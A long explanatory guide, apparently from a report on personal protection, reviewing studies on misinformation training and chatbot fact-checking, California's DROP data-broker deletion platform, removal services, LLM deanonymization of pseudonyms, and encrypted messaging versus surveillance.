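A much longer course did better. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of a course on health misinformation for students aged 13 to 18, run with the state government of Bihar, India. The trial covered 583 villages and about 13,500 students. Over 14 weeks, the students had four 90-minute classes with homework between them, while students in the control villages had English lessons. Afterwards, the trained students were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true information from false. Four months later, among 2,059 of the students, the gap was still 0.26, and it was 0.31 on political news, which the course had not mentioned. The trained students' parents had improved too.

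Amar and colleagues point out that earlier studies in poorer countries, which tested lessons no longer than a single session, had found no effect. The Bihar course may have succeeded because of its length and repetition, but its official setting may also have helped, as may the students' inexperience. Only one in ten owned a phone, and most probably had little practice in checking information. Few adults receive similar training. *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of 11 countries in which 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools.

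These averages include people who never used what they had learned, so someone who does leave the page may gain more.

### Better discernment or general disbelief

A lesson can help people reject false posts either by making them better at telling true from false, which researchers call discernment, or by making them doubt everything, including true posts.

| | False posts he rejects | True posts he rejects | Correct judgements out of 20 |
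|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 8 | 3 | 15 |
| After a lesson that only makes him suspicious | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Both lessons would get the same score on a test with only false posts. The difference between them grows in a feed where most posts are true. If 10 of 100 posts are false and the rates are the same, he makes 31 mistakes before any lesson, 29 after the lesson that improves his discernment and 47 after the one that only makes him more suspicious.

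People already tend towards doubt. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which people were worse at recognising true news than false news. It also examines 47,899 requests that X users made in January and February 2026, asking the social network's AI assistant, Grok, whether a post was true. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Grok makes mistakes, but if its verdicts are roughly right, people who doubt a post enough to ask are about as likely to be doubting a true post as a false one. People also doubted real voices and genuine emails.

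### Prebunking with videos and games

Prebunking means showing people a manipulation technique or a false claim, with its refutation, before they meet it. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players learn manipulation techniques by producing misinformation themselves. In a field trial on YouTube, 90-second videos about tricks such as emotional language and false choices ran as advertisements. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports that they reached about 5.4 million users at about $0.05 a view. The strongest effect was h = 0.13, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). An effect of that size would raise the share of right answers from 50% to roughly 56%.

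Researchers disagree about whether such training improves discernment. *Helping people spot misinformation*, by the psychologist Stafford, describes a 2023 reanalysis of earlier experiments, which found that people had only become more sceptical of all news. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reached the same conclusion with new data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) then pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos did improve discernment, without increasing general disbelief. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found no gain in discernment, only a greater tendency to call things false.

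The analyses may disagree partly because they included different studies. Stafford notes that the 33 experiments all came from one extended research group. If the group's false items shared obvious signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. The other analysis covered a wider mix of lessons, including general media literacy training, so it is a less direct test of the games and videos. Neither result is strong enough to justify relying on a prebunking game as a main defence.

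AI can write false claims in any style, which makes it more pressing to know how to judge them. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 749 US adults on false claims written by AI. One group first studied a briefing on 13 kinds of persuasion strategy, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, which included a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable they found 20 claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.80, and close to zero on familiar ones. The briefing did not change belief in true claims.

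The effects of prebunking also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that follow-up sessions to refresh people's memory made their resistance to misinformation last longer. That fits the evidence from phishing and postal fraud, where reminders seemed to matter more than the content of the lesson.

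### Prebunking particular rumours

Other prebunking targets specific claims that people are likely to meet. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a Caltech-led experiment with 5,432 registered US voters in the days before the 2024 presidential election. The researchers used GPT-4o to write material refuting rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. About one participant in nine read it as an article, and the rest got it in a scripted conversation with a chatbot. A control group got AI-written material on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement from 0 to 10.

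Prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points relative to the control group, from a starting average of about 4.7. The rumour articles raised agreement by about 0.19 points in the control group, while agreement fell by about 0.13 in the prebunked group. When 4,385 of the voters answered again one to three weeks later, after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. Agreement with rumours on the topic the prebunking material had not covered fell even more, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later, perhaps because participants had not just read articles promoting those rumours.

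These shifts are small, and because participants rated only false rumours, the experiment can't fully separate a better ability to spot falsehoods from a general tendency to disbelieve. But their confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, which would be unexpected if the material had made them suspicious of everything. After the election, that difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

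For rumours, the article worked about as well as the chatbot, but only 624 people got the article, too few to detect a small difference. So voters can probably get much of the benefit if, before the rumours start, they read a page about how officials count votes and maintain the rolls.

### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder to consider whether something is true. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) summarises earlier research in which such prompts improved people's judgements and their choices about what to share. Newer results are weaker. Guo and colleagues' prompt widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.12 points, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.46, and the analysis of 30 experiments found no significant effect on discernment.

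Trials seem not to have tested waiting before sharing on its own, so the closest evidence comes from studies of prompts. Asking "Do I know this is true?" takes a second and does no harm, but readers can't learn a new fact that way. Waiting probably helps mainly because it leaves time for a search.

### Labels and published fact-checks

Warning labels on false stories reduce belief in them, usually modestly. But readers may take the lack of a label as a sign that someone has checked a post. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labels on some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

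Most doubtful posts never get a label. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which appear under a misleading post if enough contributors with different views rate them helpful. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that at least one user had questioned, and found that 84.4% had no note at all and only 3.3% displayed one. The system can't confirm that a post is accurate either, because X does not display notes saying so, though contributors had written 2,981 of them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites a report that eight AI bots now write half of the notes that do appear.

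Professional fact-checkers leave similar gaps because they choose claims that seem worth checking and don't publish every result (*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, 2026). Finding no fact-check is therefore little evidence that a claim is true or false.

### Watermarks, origin records and detectors

AI companies can add hidden watermarks to the pictures and videos their software makes. Google's version, SynthID, alters a file in ways that people don't notice but software can detect. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites a May 2026 report that OpenAI and Nvidia are adopting SynthID, so a growing share of AI images should carry a watermark. Someone who wants to deceive can still use a generator that doesn't add one.

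A camera or editing program can attach an origin record to a file, which describes how the file was made or changed and is cryptographically signed so that later tampering can be detected. Screenshots and many uploads remove this record. Even an intact record proves only where the file came from. A genuine photograph can still have a false caption, and a camera can film a fake video playing on a screen.

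Detection software, which looks for traces of AI in a file, covers a small part of the problem even when it works. Only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% were about whether a claim was true. Where fakes are rare, most alarms from image and video detectors are probably false, as they are with voice detectors. A detector's result is therefore a reason to check further, but it is never enough to accuse somebody of faking a picture.

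General chatbots are very poor at detecting AI-made videos. When NewsGuard gave three of them Sora videos without the visible watermark, Grok failed to recognise 95% as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. Their answers seldom included a warning that they couldn't reliably recognise such videos (2.5% of tests for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok).

### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

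Chatbots do much better with written claims, as long as the question is sound. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The best four answered between 90% and 96% correctly. Accuracy was about 16% lower on average when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, and every model did worst in Hindi. Most errors came from finding the wrong source or none, so results would probably be worse for local news that few outlets cover.

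Models that had scored 88% to 96% scored only 19% to 70% when the questions contained a false detail. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the weakness matters because people checking a rumour tend to include it in their question. Asking "Did this happen, and which news organisations reported it from the scene?" should therefore work better than asking "Why did officers arrest a six-year-old at the border?", which assumes the arrest happened.

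On disputed posts, a chatbot may do about as well as a human expert, but experts often disagree with one another. Wack and Warren cite a comparison on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. In Wack and Warren's own data, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Asking for links gives the user something to check, and opening them matters because a chatbot may cite a page that does not support its answer.

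*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in false claims but did not give them a lasting ability to spot new ones. Anyone who wants that skill will have to practise some of the searches without the chatbot.

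## Reducing what companies and AI tools can learn about you

People can protect themselves before a fraudulent call or video arrives by reducing the personal data that helps a stranger single them out and invent a story that fits. Browser and phone settings block some data collection, and Californians can now send a single free deletion request to more than 600 data brokers. But a language model can still infer private facts, and sometimes a name, from ordinary posts, so a pseudonym protects people much less than it used to.

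### How a profile is built

The woman from the earlier example posts under a nickname about a delayed tram, a knee operation and a school reunion. Companies can learn about her in four ways.

| How the data arises | Example | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives it | Her date of birth, typed into a pharmacy's loyalty scheme | Leaving optional fields blank, erasure requests | Data the pharmacy may lawfully keep |
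| Companies track it | Pages about knee pain, location from a weather app | Tracker blocking, opt-out signal, phone settings | What each site or app records for itself |
| Companies buy it | Address, age band and purchases from a data broker | Deletion requests, removal services | Public records, brokers that ignore the law |
| A model infers it | "Woman in her fifties, recent surgery, lives in a city with trams" | Posting fewer details | Guesses based on other people's data |

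Data brokers usually link records about a person by email address or phone number. If someone uses the same email address for a loyalty scheme and a social media account, a broker can merge the two records. Several email services and browsers offer forwarding addresses, and using a different one for each shop makes merging harder.

Data brokers may hold information about people's reproductive health, citizenship, sexual orientation, union membership and precise location, among other data, according to *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), a notice from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy. The data can also end up with governments and developers of generative AI, according to the notice.

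### Tracker blocking and the opt-out signal

Opening a news article usually makes the browser contact companies the reader has never heard of, because the page loads adverts, measuring scripts and share buttons from other firms' servers. Each firm learns which site the reader is on and can read its own cookie, a small file with an ID number that it left in the browser earlier. A firm whose files appear on thousands of sites can link one person's visits across all of them.

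A tracker blocker stops the browser from sending data to firms on a list of known trackers. Safari and Firefox block many trackers by default. Chrome users can turn off third-party cookies in the settings or install an extension such as Privacy Badger. Blocking works without the firms' cooperation, but it misses trackers that aren't on the list. Some sites also recognise a browser by its combination of screen size, fonts and other settings, a technique called fingerprinting. A shop can still record what its customers do and send their email addresses to an advertising company, which matches them with its users' accounts.

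The opt-out signal, Global Privacy Control, relies on the law. The browser attaches a short code to every request to signal that the visitor refuses the sale or sharing of their data. Companies covered by California's Consumer Privacy Act must treat the code as a formal opt-out, and several other US states have similar rules. Most sites ignored an older signal, Do Not Track, which had no such legal force. Firefox and Brave have Global Privacy Control built in, Privacy Badger adds it to other browsers, and a California law will require browsers to offer it from January 2027. CalPrivacy's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists amendments to the rules on opt-out signals for discussion in November.

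A visitor can't easily see whether a firm obeys the signal, and a firm that obeys may still collect the data for its own use. Turning on both the signal and the blocker makes sense because the signal also applies to firms that the blocker misses. Setting up both takes a few minutes in each browser.

### Advertising identifiers and app permissions

On phones, the mobile advertising identifier works much like a cookie. Different apps can read this code, which lets a broker combine location data from a weather app with a list of purchases from a game. On an iPhone, apps have to ask before they use it, and turning off "Allow Apps to Request to Track" blocks all such requests. On Android, the user can delete the identifier in the privacy settings, under ads.

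Deleting the code doesn't erase the records brokers already hold under it. Californians should enter the code in the state's deletion platform before deleting it, because some brokers can find a person's records only by using it. CalPrivacy publishes instructions for finding the code.

Location is probably the most important app permission. Earlier research cited by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, whose study is described below, found that four points in place and time could single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. Home and workplace already supply two of these points. Most apps work well enough with approximate location, or with access only while the app is open, and many need no location at all. Even without location access, an app can estimate the user's city from the phone's internet address.

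### Access and erasure requests

These settings limit future collection, but people have to make a request to see or delete data that a company already has. In the EU and the UK, anyone can request a copy of their data and, with exceptions, its deletion. The company normally has a month to respond. California and some other US states give similar rights against larger businesses.

Asking for a copy of the data first is best, because the reply may show where the company got it and so whom to ask next. Few people have time to write to every company they have dealt with, and requests are most useful for those that hold sensitive information or many years of records, such as a pharmacy, a dating site or a social network the person no longer uses. Anyone who wants to keep an account should check whether the company will close it after deleting the data.

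In California, a business may currently keep information it bought from someone else, even after a deletion request. For example, a pharmacy could delete a customer's purchase history but keep an estimate of her income from a data broker. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a new law that ends this exception in January 2027. The law also lets businesses keep a list of people who have asked for deletion, so that newly bought data does not recreate their records.

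Companies have sometimes made these requests needlessly difficult. The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that code on websites could make it harder for people to have their data removed, and that much of this code disappeared after journalists exposed it. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that an Iowa broker settled with the regulator over allegations that it had demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out. Someone who faces such a demand can refuse to give more than the company needs to find their record, and can complain to the regulator.

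### DROP, California's single deletion request

Writing to brokers one by one is hopeless for most people, because there are hundreds of them and few people know their names. California's Delete Act of 2023 created a single request for all registered brokers, through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP. The platform opened in January 2026 and is free. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) puts the time it takes at under ten minutes. The process works like this:

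1. The user proves that they live in California through a separate state system. DROP stores only the result of that check.
2. The user enters a name, date of birth, ZIP code, email address and phone number. They can add a phone's advertising identifier, a car's identification number and an identifier for an internet-connected TV.
3. DROP converts the entries into hashes. A hash is a scrambled code that a formula produces from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but the code doesn't reveal the text.
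4. The hashes go into six lists. Three contain combinations or single details that most people have (name with date of birth and ZIP code, email address, phone number), and the others cover advertising identifiers, name with car number, and TV identifiers.
5. Since 1 August 2026, each registered broker has had to download the lists that fit its data at least once every 45 days.
6. The broker puts its own records into the standard format, for example by removing capital letters and special characters. It then applies the same formula and looks for identical codes.
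7. When two codes match, the broker must delete the person's data, including anything it has inferred about them, unless an exemption applies. It must also tell its contractors to do so, and report the result to DROP within 45 days.

An answer can take 90 days if someone signs up the day after a broker's download, since they may wait 45 days for the next download and another 45 for the result. One request is enough, because brokers must keep a list of the people who asked and check new data against that list before selling the data.

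Hashing keeps people from casually reading the lists, but a dishonest broker could recover the phone numbers by running every possible ten-digit number, fewer than 10 billion in all, through the formula. The rules in CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* forbid brokers from using the data they keep for any other purpose. The broker would also learn little more than that someone with that number wants their data deleted.

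### Why a record may survive

Two hashes match only if the underlying text is identical after formatting. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, so a broker that has a person under a maiden name or an old ZIP code may not find them on the list if they signed up with their current details.

| What the broker has | Result in DROP | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| A file under her current email address | Record deleted | The broker erases it, apart from exempt data |
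| A file under an email address she gave up years ago, with no other details that match | Record not found | The broker keeps it |
| A file under a landline number she shares with her husband | Record opted out of sale | The broker keeps data on both of them but may no longer sell it |
| A property record from the county | Record exempted | The broker may keep it |

Her opt-out also covers her husband, because a broker that finds several people behind one identifier has to stop selling data about all of them. "Record not found" is the least helpful answer, since it can mean either that the broker has no data on her or that it failed to recognise her.

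Brokers can also miss people because of how they choose lists. A broker that has both an email address and a phone number for everyone in its files may download only one of the two lists. If it picks the email list and has an old address for someone, it will miss that person even though the phone number would have matched. Users can avoid this by filling in every field and adding old addresses as well as current ones. This remedy has a limit, though. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* reports that some users wanted to enter more than three email addresses, and people who use a separate address for every shop will have far more than that.

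Even after a successful match, a broker may keep some data. Tobin (2026) describes the regulations' exemptions in *The Fine Print*, a blog series from a company that offers a privacy app. A broker may keep information that the person gave it directly and the few details it needs to continue honouring the request. It may leave copies in backup systems until it restores or uses them. Public records and some health information covered by other privacy laws are also exempt.

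### First results and enforcement

Over 300,000 people had signed up by the beginning of June, under 1% of California's roughly 39 million residents (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026). By late November the number had passed 600,000, or about 1.5% (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026). This is one of the few uptake figures in the formula for harm avoided that comes from an actual count. Uptake is low for a free service that takes ten minutes, although the total nearly doubled in six months.

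The first results look good for those who did sign up. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) states that by early October 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. By mid-October, over 150 of the more than 660 brokers, a little under a quarter, had deleted a typical user's data. The others may have had no data, failed to find a match, claimed an exemption or not yet replied. The published figures don't show how many fall into each group.

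The brokers report these deletions themselves. Tobin points out that a count of their reports measures what they claim to have deleted, and that one deletion may cover a single field or a full profile. Independent audits begin in 2028, and CalPrivacy started formal rulemaking for them in November 2026. Until then, users can roughly check the results by searching their own name before signing up and again a few months later.

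A broker that ignores deletion requests faces a fine of $200 per request per day, so one that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Penalties so far have been far smaller and have mostly concerned registration. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026) lists fines of up to $56,600 for brokers that failed to register, and one company that agreed to stop operating through 2028. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker paid $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour DROP requests. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes three fines of $10,800 to $12,200 for firms that wrongly reported selling data to foreign actors. No fine for failing to delete data seems to have been announced yet.

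Nobody seems to have measured whether DROP users receive fewer scam calls or less convincing ones. CalPrivacy says only that a request may help reduce the chance that somebody sells the data for spam or fraud. Researchers could find out by inviting a random selection of Californians to use DROP, then counting the unwanted calls that they and uninvited Californians receive over the next year.

### Paid removal services

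People outside California have no equivalent platform. Vermont, Texas and Oregon also require data brokers to register, so residents can at least find out which companies to contact. Commercial services offer to send the requests for them, usually for $20 to $250 a year, but two independent tests found that these services leave much of the data in place.

In 2023, Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* tested seven services meant to remove people's profiles from people-search sites, which sell details about private individuals such as addresses, relatives and court records. The researchers signed up 28 volunteers from New York and California, four per service, and looked for their profiles on 13 popular sites. They filled in the sites' opt-out forms by hand for another four volunteers.

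| Method | Cost per year | Profiles gone after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out by hand | $0 | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 4% |

The services removed 117 of 332 profiles, or 35%. Price did not predict quality well, as the cheapest service did almost as well as the most expensive one. With only four people per service, small differences are not meaningful, but the gap between 65% and 4% is too large to ignore. The researchers gave each service only basic details and did not answer follow-up questions, so customers who provide more information might get better results. California's privacy law made no visible difference at the time. The services removed about 36% of profiles for people there, compared with 43% in New York.

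The other test, *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), followed 71 Americans, mostly students, who each used one of four services for a month. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they found. But participants recognised only 41.1% of the records as being about them, and the rest presumably belonged to people with similar names or birth dates. If the services removed customers' records and other people's records at the same rate, only about a fifth of the records they found were both about the customer and removed within the month. The service that covered the most brokers found the fewest records, so a long list of brokers was not a sign of quality.

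Neither test shows how soon the data comes back. Consumer Reports notes that profiles sometimes reappear after weeks or months, but it did not recheck a site once a profile was gone, while He and colleagues followed people for only a month. Someone who cancels a subscription after a successful first round may therefore find the same profiles online again.

The services also need personal data to work, and He and colleagues found that those covering more brokers tended to ask for more of it. Some reserve the right to transfer it if somebody buys the company. For Americans outside California, the most sensible order is to search for their own names, opt out by hand from the sites on the first page of results, and pay for a cheap service only if that takes too long. Californians should start with DROP. They may still need to opt out of people-search sites by hand, because those sites use many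 public records, which brokers may keep. DROP also can't reach unregistered brokers, and 71.7% of the brokers that removal services covered in He and colleagues' data were not on any state's register.

### What a pseudonym is worth now

None of these requests applies to what people publish themselves. Language models have made it cheap to identify the person behind a pseudonym, which weakens the usual advice to post under one. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how cheaply this can be done, using accounts whose owners the researchers already knew.

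Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and links from the summaries. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named the right person in 226 cases (67%), named the wrong person in 25, and gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

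A larger experiment started from the name and looked for the pseudonym, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system pulled out identifying details such as jobs, places and interests, then searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the 100 with the most similar details. A model picked the best candidate, and a stronger model judged how certain the match was. When the researchers set the system to answer only if it was very sure, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of attributes without a language model, found 0.1%.

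These people had published the link themselves, so they had not tried very hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The experiments therefore don't measure the risk to a careful writer, but they show that a curious stranger no longer needs time or skill to try to identify people, and can make the attempt on thousands of accounts at once.

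An attacker may not need the target's name. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred location, occupation and income from ordinary posts with high accuracy, and a system of four AI agents that extracted personal attributes correctly 85% to 92% of the time. They add that in the spear phishing test on 101 people, where AI emails did as well as human experts' emails, the AI had built comprehensive profiles of 88% of its targets from public information. A fraudster who knows that an account's owner is a recently widowed nurse in Ohio already has most of the details needed for a believable story.

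Wrong answers also do harm. In the first experiment, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong. If angry users relied on it to find the authors of posts, they would harass some people who hadn't written them.

### Separate accounts and rewritten posts

Starting a new account offers limited protection. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, a year apart, and mixed the later sets with comments from 5,000 other people. This imitates someone abandoning one account and opening another. The system linked the two sets for about a third of the users, at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct. Two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than two accounts deliberately kept separate, so the share may be lower for real pairs of accounts.

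Using separate accounts for different subjects seems to help. The researchers also tried to link people's comments in Reddit's main film forum with their comments in smaller film forums, using only the films they discussed. At a setting where 90% of matches were right, the system found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Each shared detail makes a link more likely, so an account about an illness is safer if it never mentions the owner's job, town, children or hobbies, and the owner discusses those from another account.

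Removing names from a text does little. In the first experiment, the agent identified people even though the researchers had already taken out the direct identifiers. It also searched for 33 scientists who had talked about their past research in interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. Lermen and colleagues judge that it correctly identified nine. Changing one's writing style would not have defeated these systems either, since they relied mainly on what people said.

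Making facts vaguer is more promising. For example, "My surgeon at the university hospital cancelled twice in March" could become "my operation was postponed". Lermen and colleagues cite work in which language models rewrote texts to hide the author's traits while keeping the texts useful, and other work in which enough context remained to reveal sensitive facts. A writer can ask a model what a stranger could infer from a draft, and remove or blur those details. A local model, which runs on the user's own device, is the better choice, because pasting the draft into an online assistant reveals the author's identity to the company that runs it.

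A website can also expose its users by accident. Lermen and colleagues describe research in which Ederer and colleagues exploited a flaw in how an anonymous economics forum generated usernames, and recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of the posts. The users could have prevented this only by hiding their addresses beforehand.

A pseudonym still stops an acquaintance from finding a post with a simple name search, which is enough for complaints about a landlord or questions about a rash. But a whistleblower, or someone hiding from a violent partner, should put as little as possible in writing, use a new account once for a single purpose, and assume that somebody will spend a few dollars trying to find them. Deleting old posts also helps, although it can't remove copies that others have already made.

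### What other people give away

A person who does all this still appears in other people's data. The woman with the knee operation can delete her posts, but her sister may have posted a photograph from the hospital with her name under it. A friend may have let an app copy an address book that contains her phone number and birthday. She can ask them to remove these things, and an erasure request to the company that holds them may work, but often she won't know they exist.

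Companies can also guess facts about a woman from the records of people who resemble her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has the records of 10,000 women, and that 70% of those in their late fifties who just bought a shower stool have recently had surgery. If the company knows only her age and that purchase, it can guess that she recently had surgery and be right seven times in ten. Even if she was one of the 10,000 and has her record deleted, the pattern in the other 9,999 records will be practically the same.

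Under DROP, California's data deletion platform, a broker has to delete its guesses about a person along with the rest of their file. A shop that got the person's details directly from them is not covered, and it can make the same guesses at their next purchase. The guesses would become less reliable only if a large share of the people whose data they are based on withdrew it, and so far about 1.5% of Californians have asked brokers to delete their data.

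## Protecting messages, location and face from surveillance

Employers, police forces, thieves and jealous partners may want to know what a person says in private and where they go. Messages are the easiest to protect, because apps such as WhatsApp and Signal already scramble them so that the company carrying them can't read them. Location is harder, since a phone can't receive calls without revealing roughly where it is. Almost nothing people can wear or install reliably stops a camera from recognising them.

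### One message from phone to phone

End-to-end encryption means that only the devices of the sender and the recipient can read a message, and the service carrying it cannot. Suppose the woman with the knee operation writes to her sister on Signal: "Surgery on Tuesday, don't tell Mum." In simplified form, this happens:

1. When the sisters installed the app, each phone created a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it sent to Signal.
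2. The woman's phone fetches her sister's public key and combines it with its own private key. Her sister's phone combines the opposite pair, and both arrive at the same secret. Nobody can feasibly work it out from the public keys alone.
3. The woman's phone uses the secret to make a key for this one message, and scrambles the text with it.
4. Signal's server passes on the scrambled text, and her sister's phone turns it back into words.

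| Where the message is | Who can read it | What else is visible |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's phone | She can, and so can any software that reads her screen or typing | Everything |
| Her Wi-Fi and internet provider | Nobody | That her phone is in contact with Signal |
| Signal's server | Nobody | Which account should receive it, and when |
| Her sister's phone | Her sister, and anyone who sees the lock screen | Everything |
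| A cloud backup of either phone | Depends on the settings | Depends on the settings |

The phones change the key for every message, so someone who recorded the scrambled traffic and later steals a key still can't read the older messages. The weak point is step 2, because a dishonest service could hand out a false public key, then intercept and read the messages. To check for this, two people can meet and compare the number that Signal and WhatsApp show for their chat. Few people need to do this, but a journalist and a source should.

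Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption for every personal chat. Apple's iMessage uses it between Apple devices, and Telegram only in its "secret chats". Ordinary phone calls, text messages and most emails are not protected this way. More than three billion people use WhatsApp, and almost all of them have this protection because it is on by default.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Metadata is data about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. If a woman calls a cancer clinic, then her sister, then a solicitor who handles wills, the order of the calls reveals most of what is happening. No setting fully hides metadata from the company that carries the calls, so the choice of app matters more than its settings. WhatsApp keeps more metadata than Signal. When US courts have demanded Signal's records, the company has said it could supply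 only the date someone registered and the date they last connected.

A backup can undo the encryption. If either sister's phone saves its chats to a cloud service that holds the key, the service can read them, and so can a criminal who gets into the account. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on the user's devices, so Apple can't open the data even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). Users who lose both their devices and their recovery key lose the data. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025, but people elsewhere could still turn it on in late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

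The recipient of a message can always show it to someone else, and hackers have found a way to receive messages secretly. Messaging apps let people link a computer to their account by scanning a QR code. In February 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that hackers aligned with Russia had tricked Signal users into scanning codes that linked the victims' accounts to the hackers' devices. Every new message then went to both the victim and the hackers.

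Anyone who unlocks a phone can read what its owner reads, and spyware lets attackers do so remotely. In January 2025, WhatsApp said it had warned roughly 90 people, including journalists, that attackers had targeted them with spyware from Paragon. Such tools are expensive, so most people have more to fear from a partner who knows their passcode and installs a tracking app.

AI features can make another copy of a conversation. Microsoft's Recall, an optional feature on some Windows computers, takes frequent pictures of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. The pictures stay on the computer, but they can preserve a message that its sender had set to disappear. Signal responded in May 2025 by making its Windows app block screenshots by default. An assistant that summarises unread chats also processes the decrypted text. If this happens in the cloud, the text leaves the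 phone, and its privacy depends on how the company has built its servers.

| Gap | Setting or habit | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Use Signal for sensitive contacts, and route its calls through Signal's servers to hide the internet address | The service still handles the connection |
| Backups | Turn on WhatsApp's encrypted backup, and Advanced Data Protection where Apple offers it | The other person's backup |
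| Recipient and linked devices | Set messages to disappear, and check the list of linked devices now and then | Screenshots, or a photo of the screen |
| Seized phone | Use a long passcode, hide message text on the lock screen, switch the phone off before a risky situation | Pressure or a legal order to unlock it |
| Infected phone | Install updates at once, and use Lockdown Mode (iPhone) or Advanced Protection (Android) if at high risk | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
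| AI features | Turn off Recall and cloud summaries, and refuse assistants access to messages and notifications | AI features on the other person's device |

WhatsApp's "advanced chat privacy" setting partly closes the last gap by stopping everyone in a chat from exporting it or using its messages in the app's AI features. It can't control other software on the recipient's phone.

### What AI adds to surveillance

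Governments and companies have long been able to record far more than anyone had time to hear. Davies and Abraham (2025), in the Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. By July 2025, servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although some of it may not have been calls. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear that much.

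The same reporters had described in March 2025 how the unit was training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts could ask it about particular people. They couldn't establish whether the unit had used the model. Microsoft said in September that its review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the use of its storage and AI services, and it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

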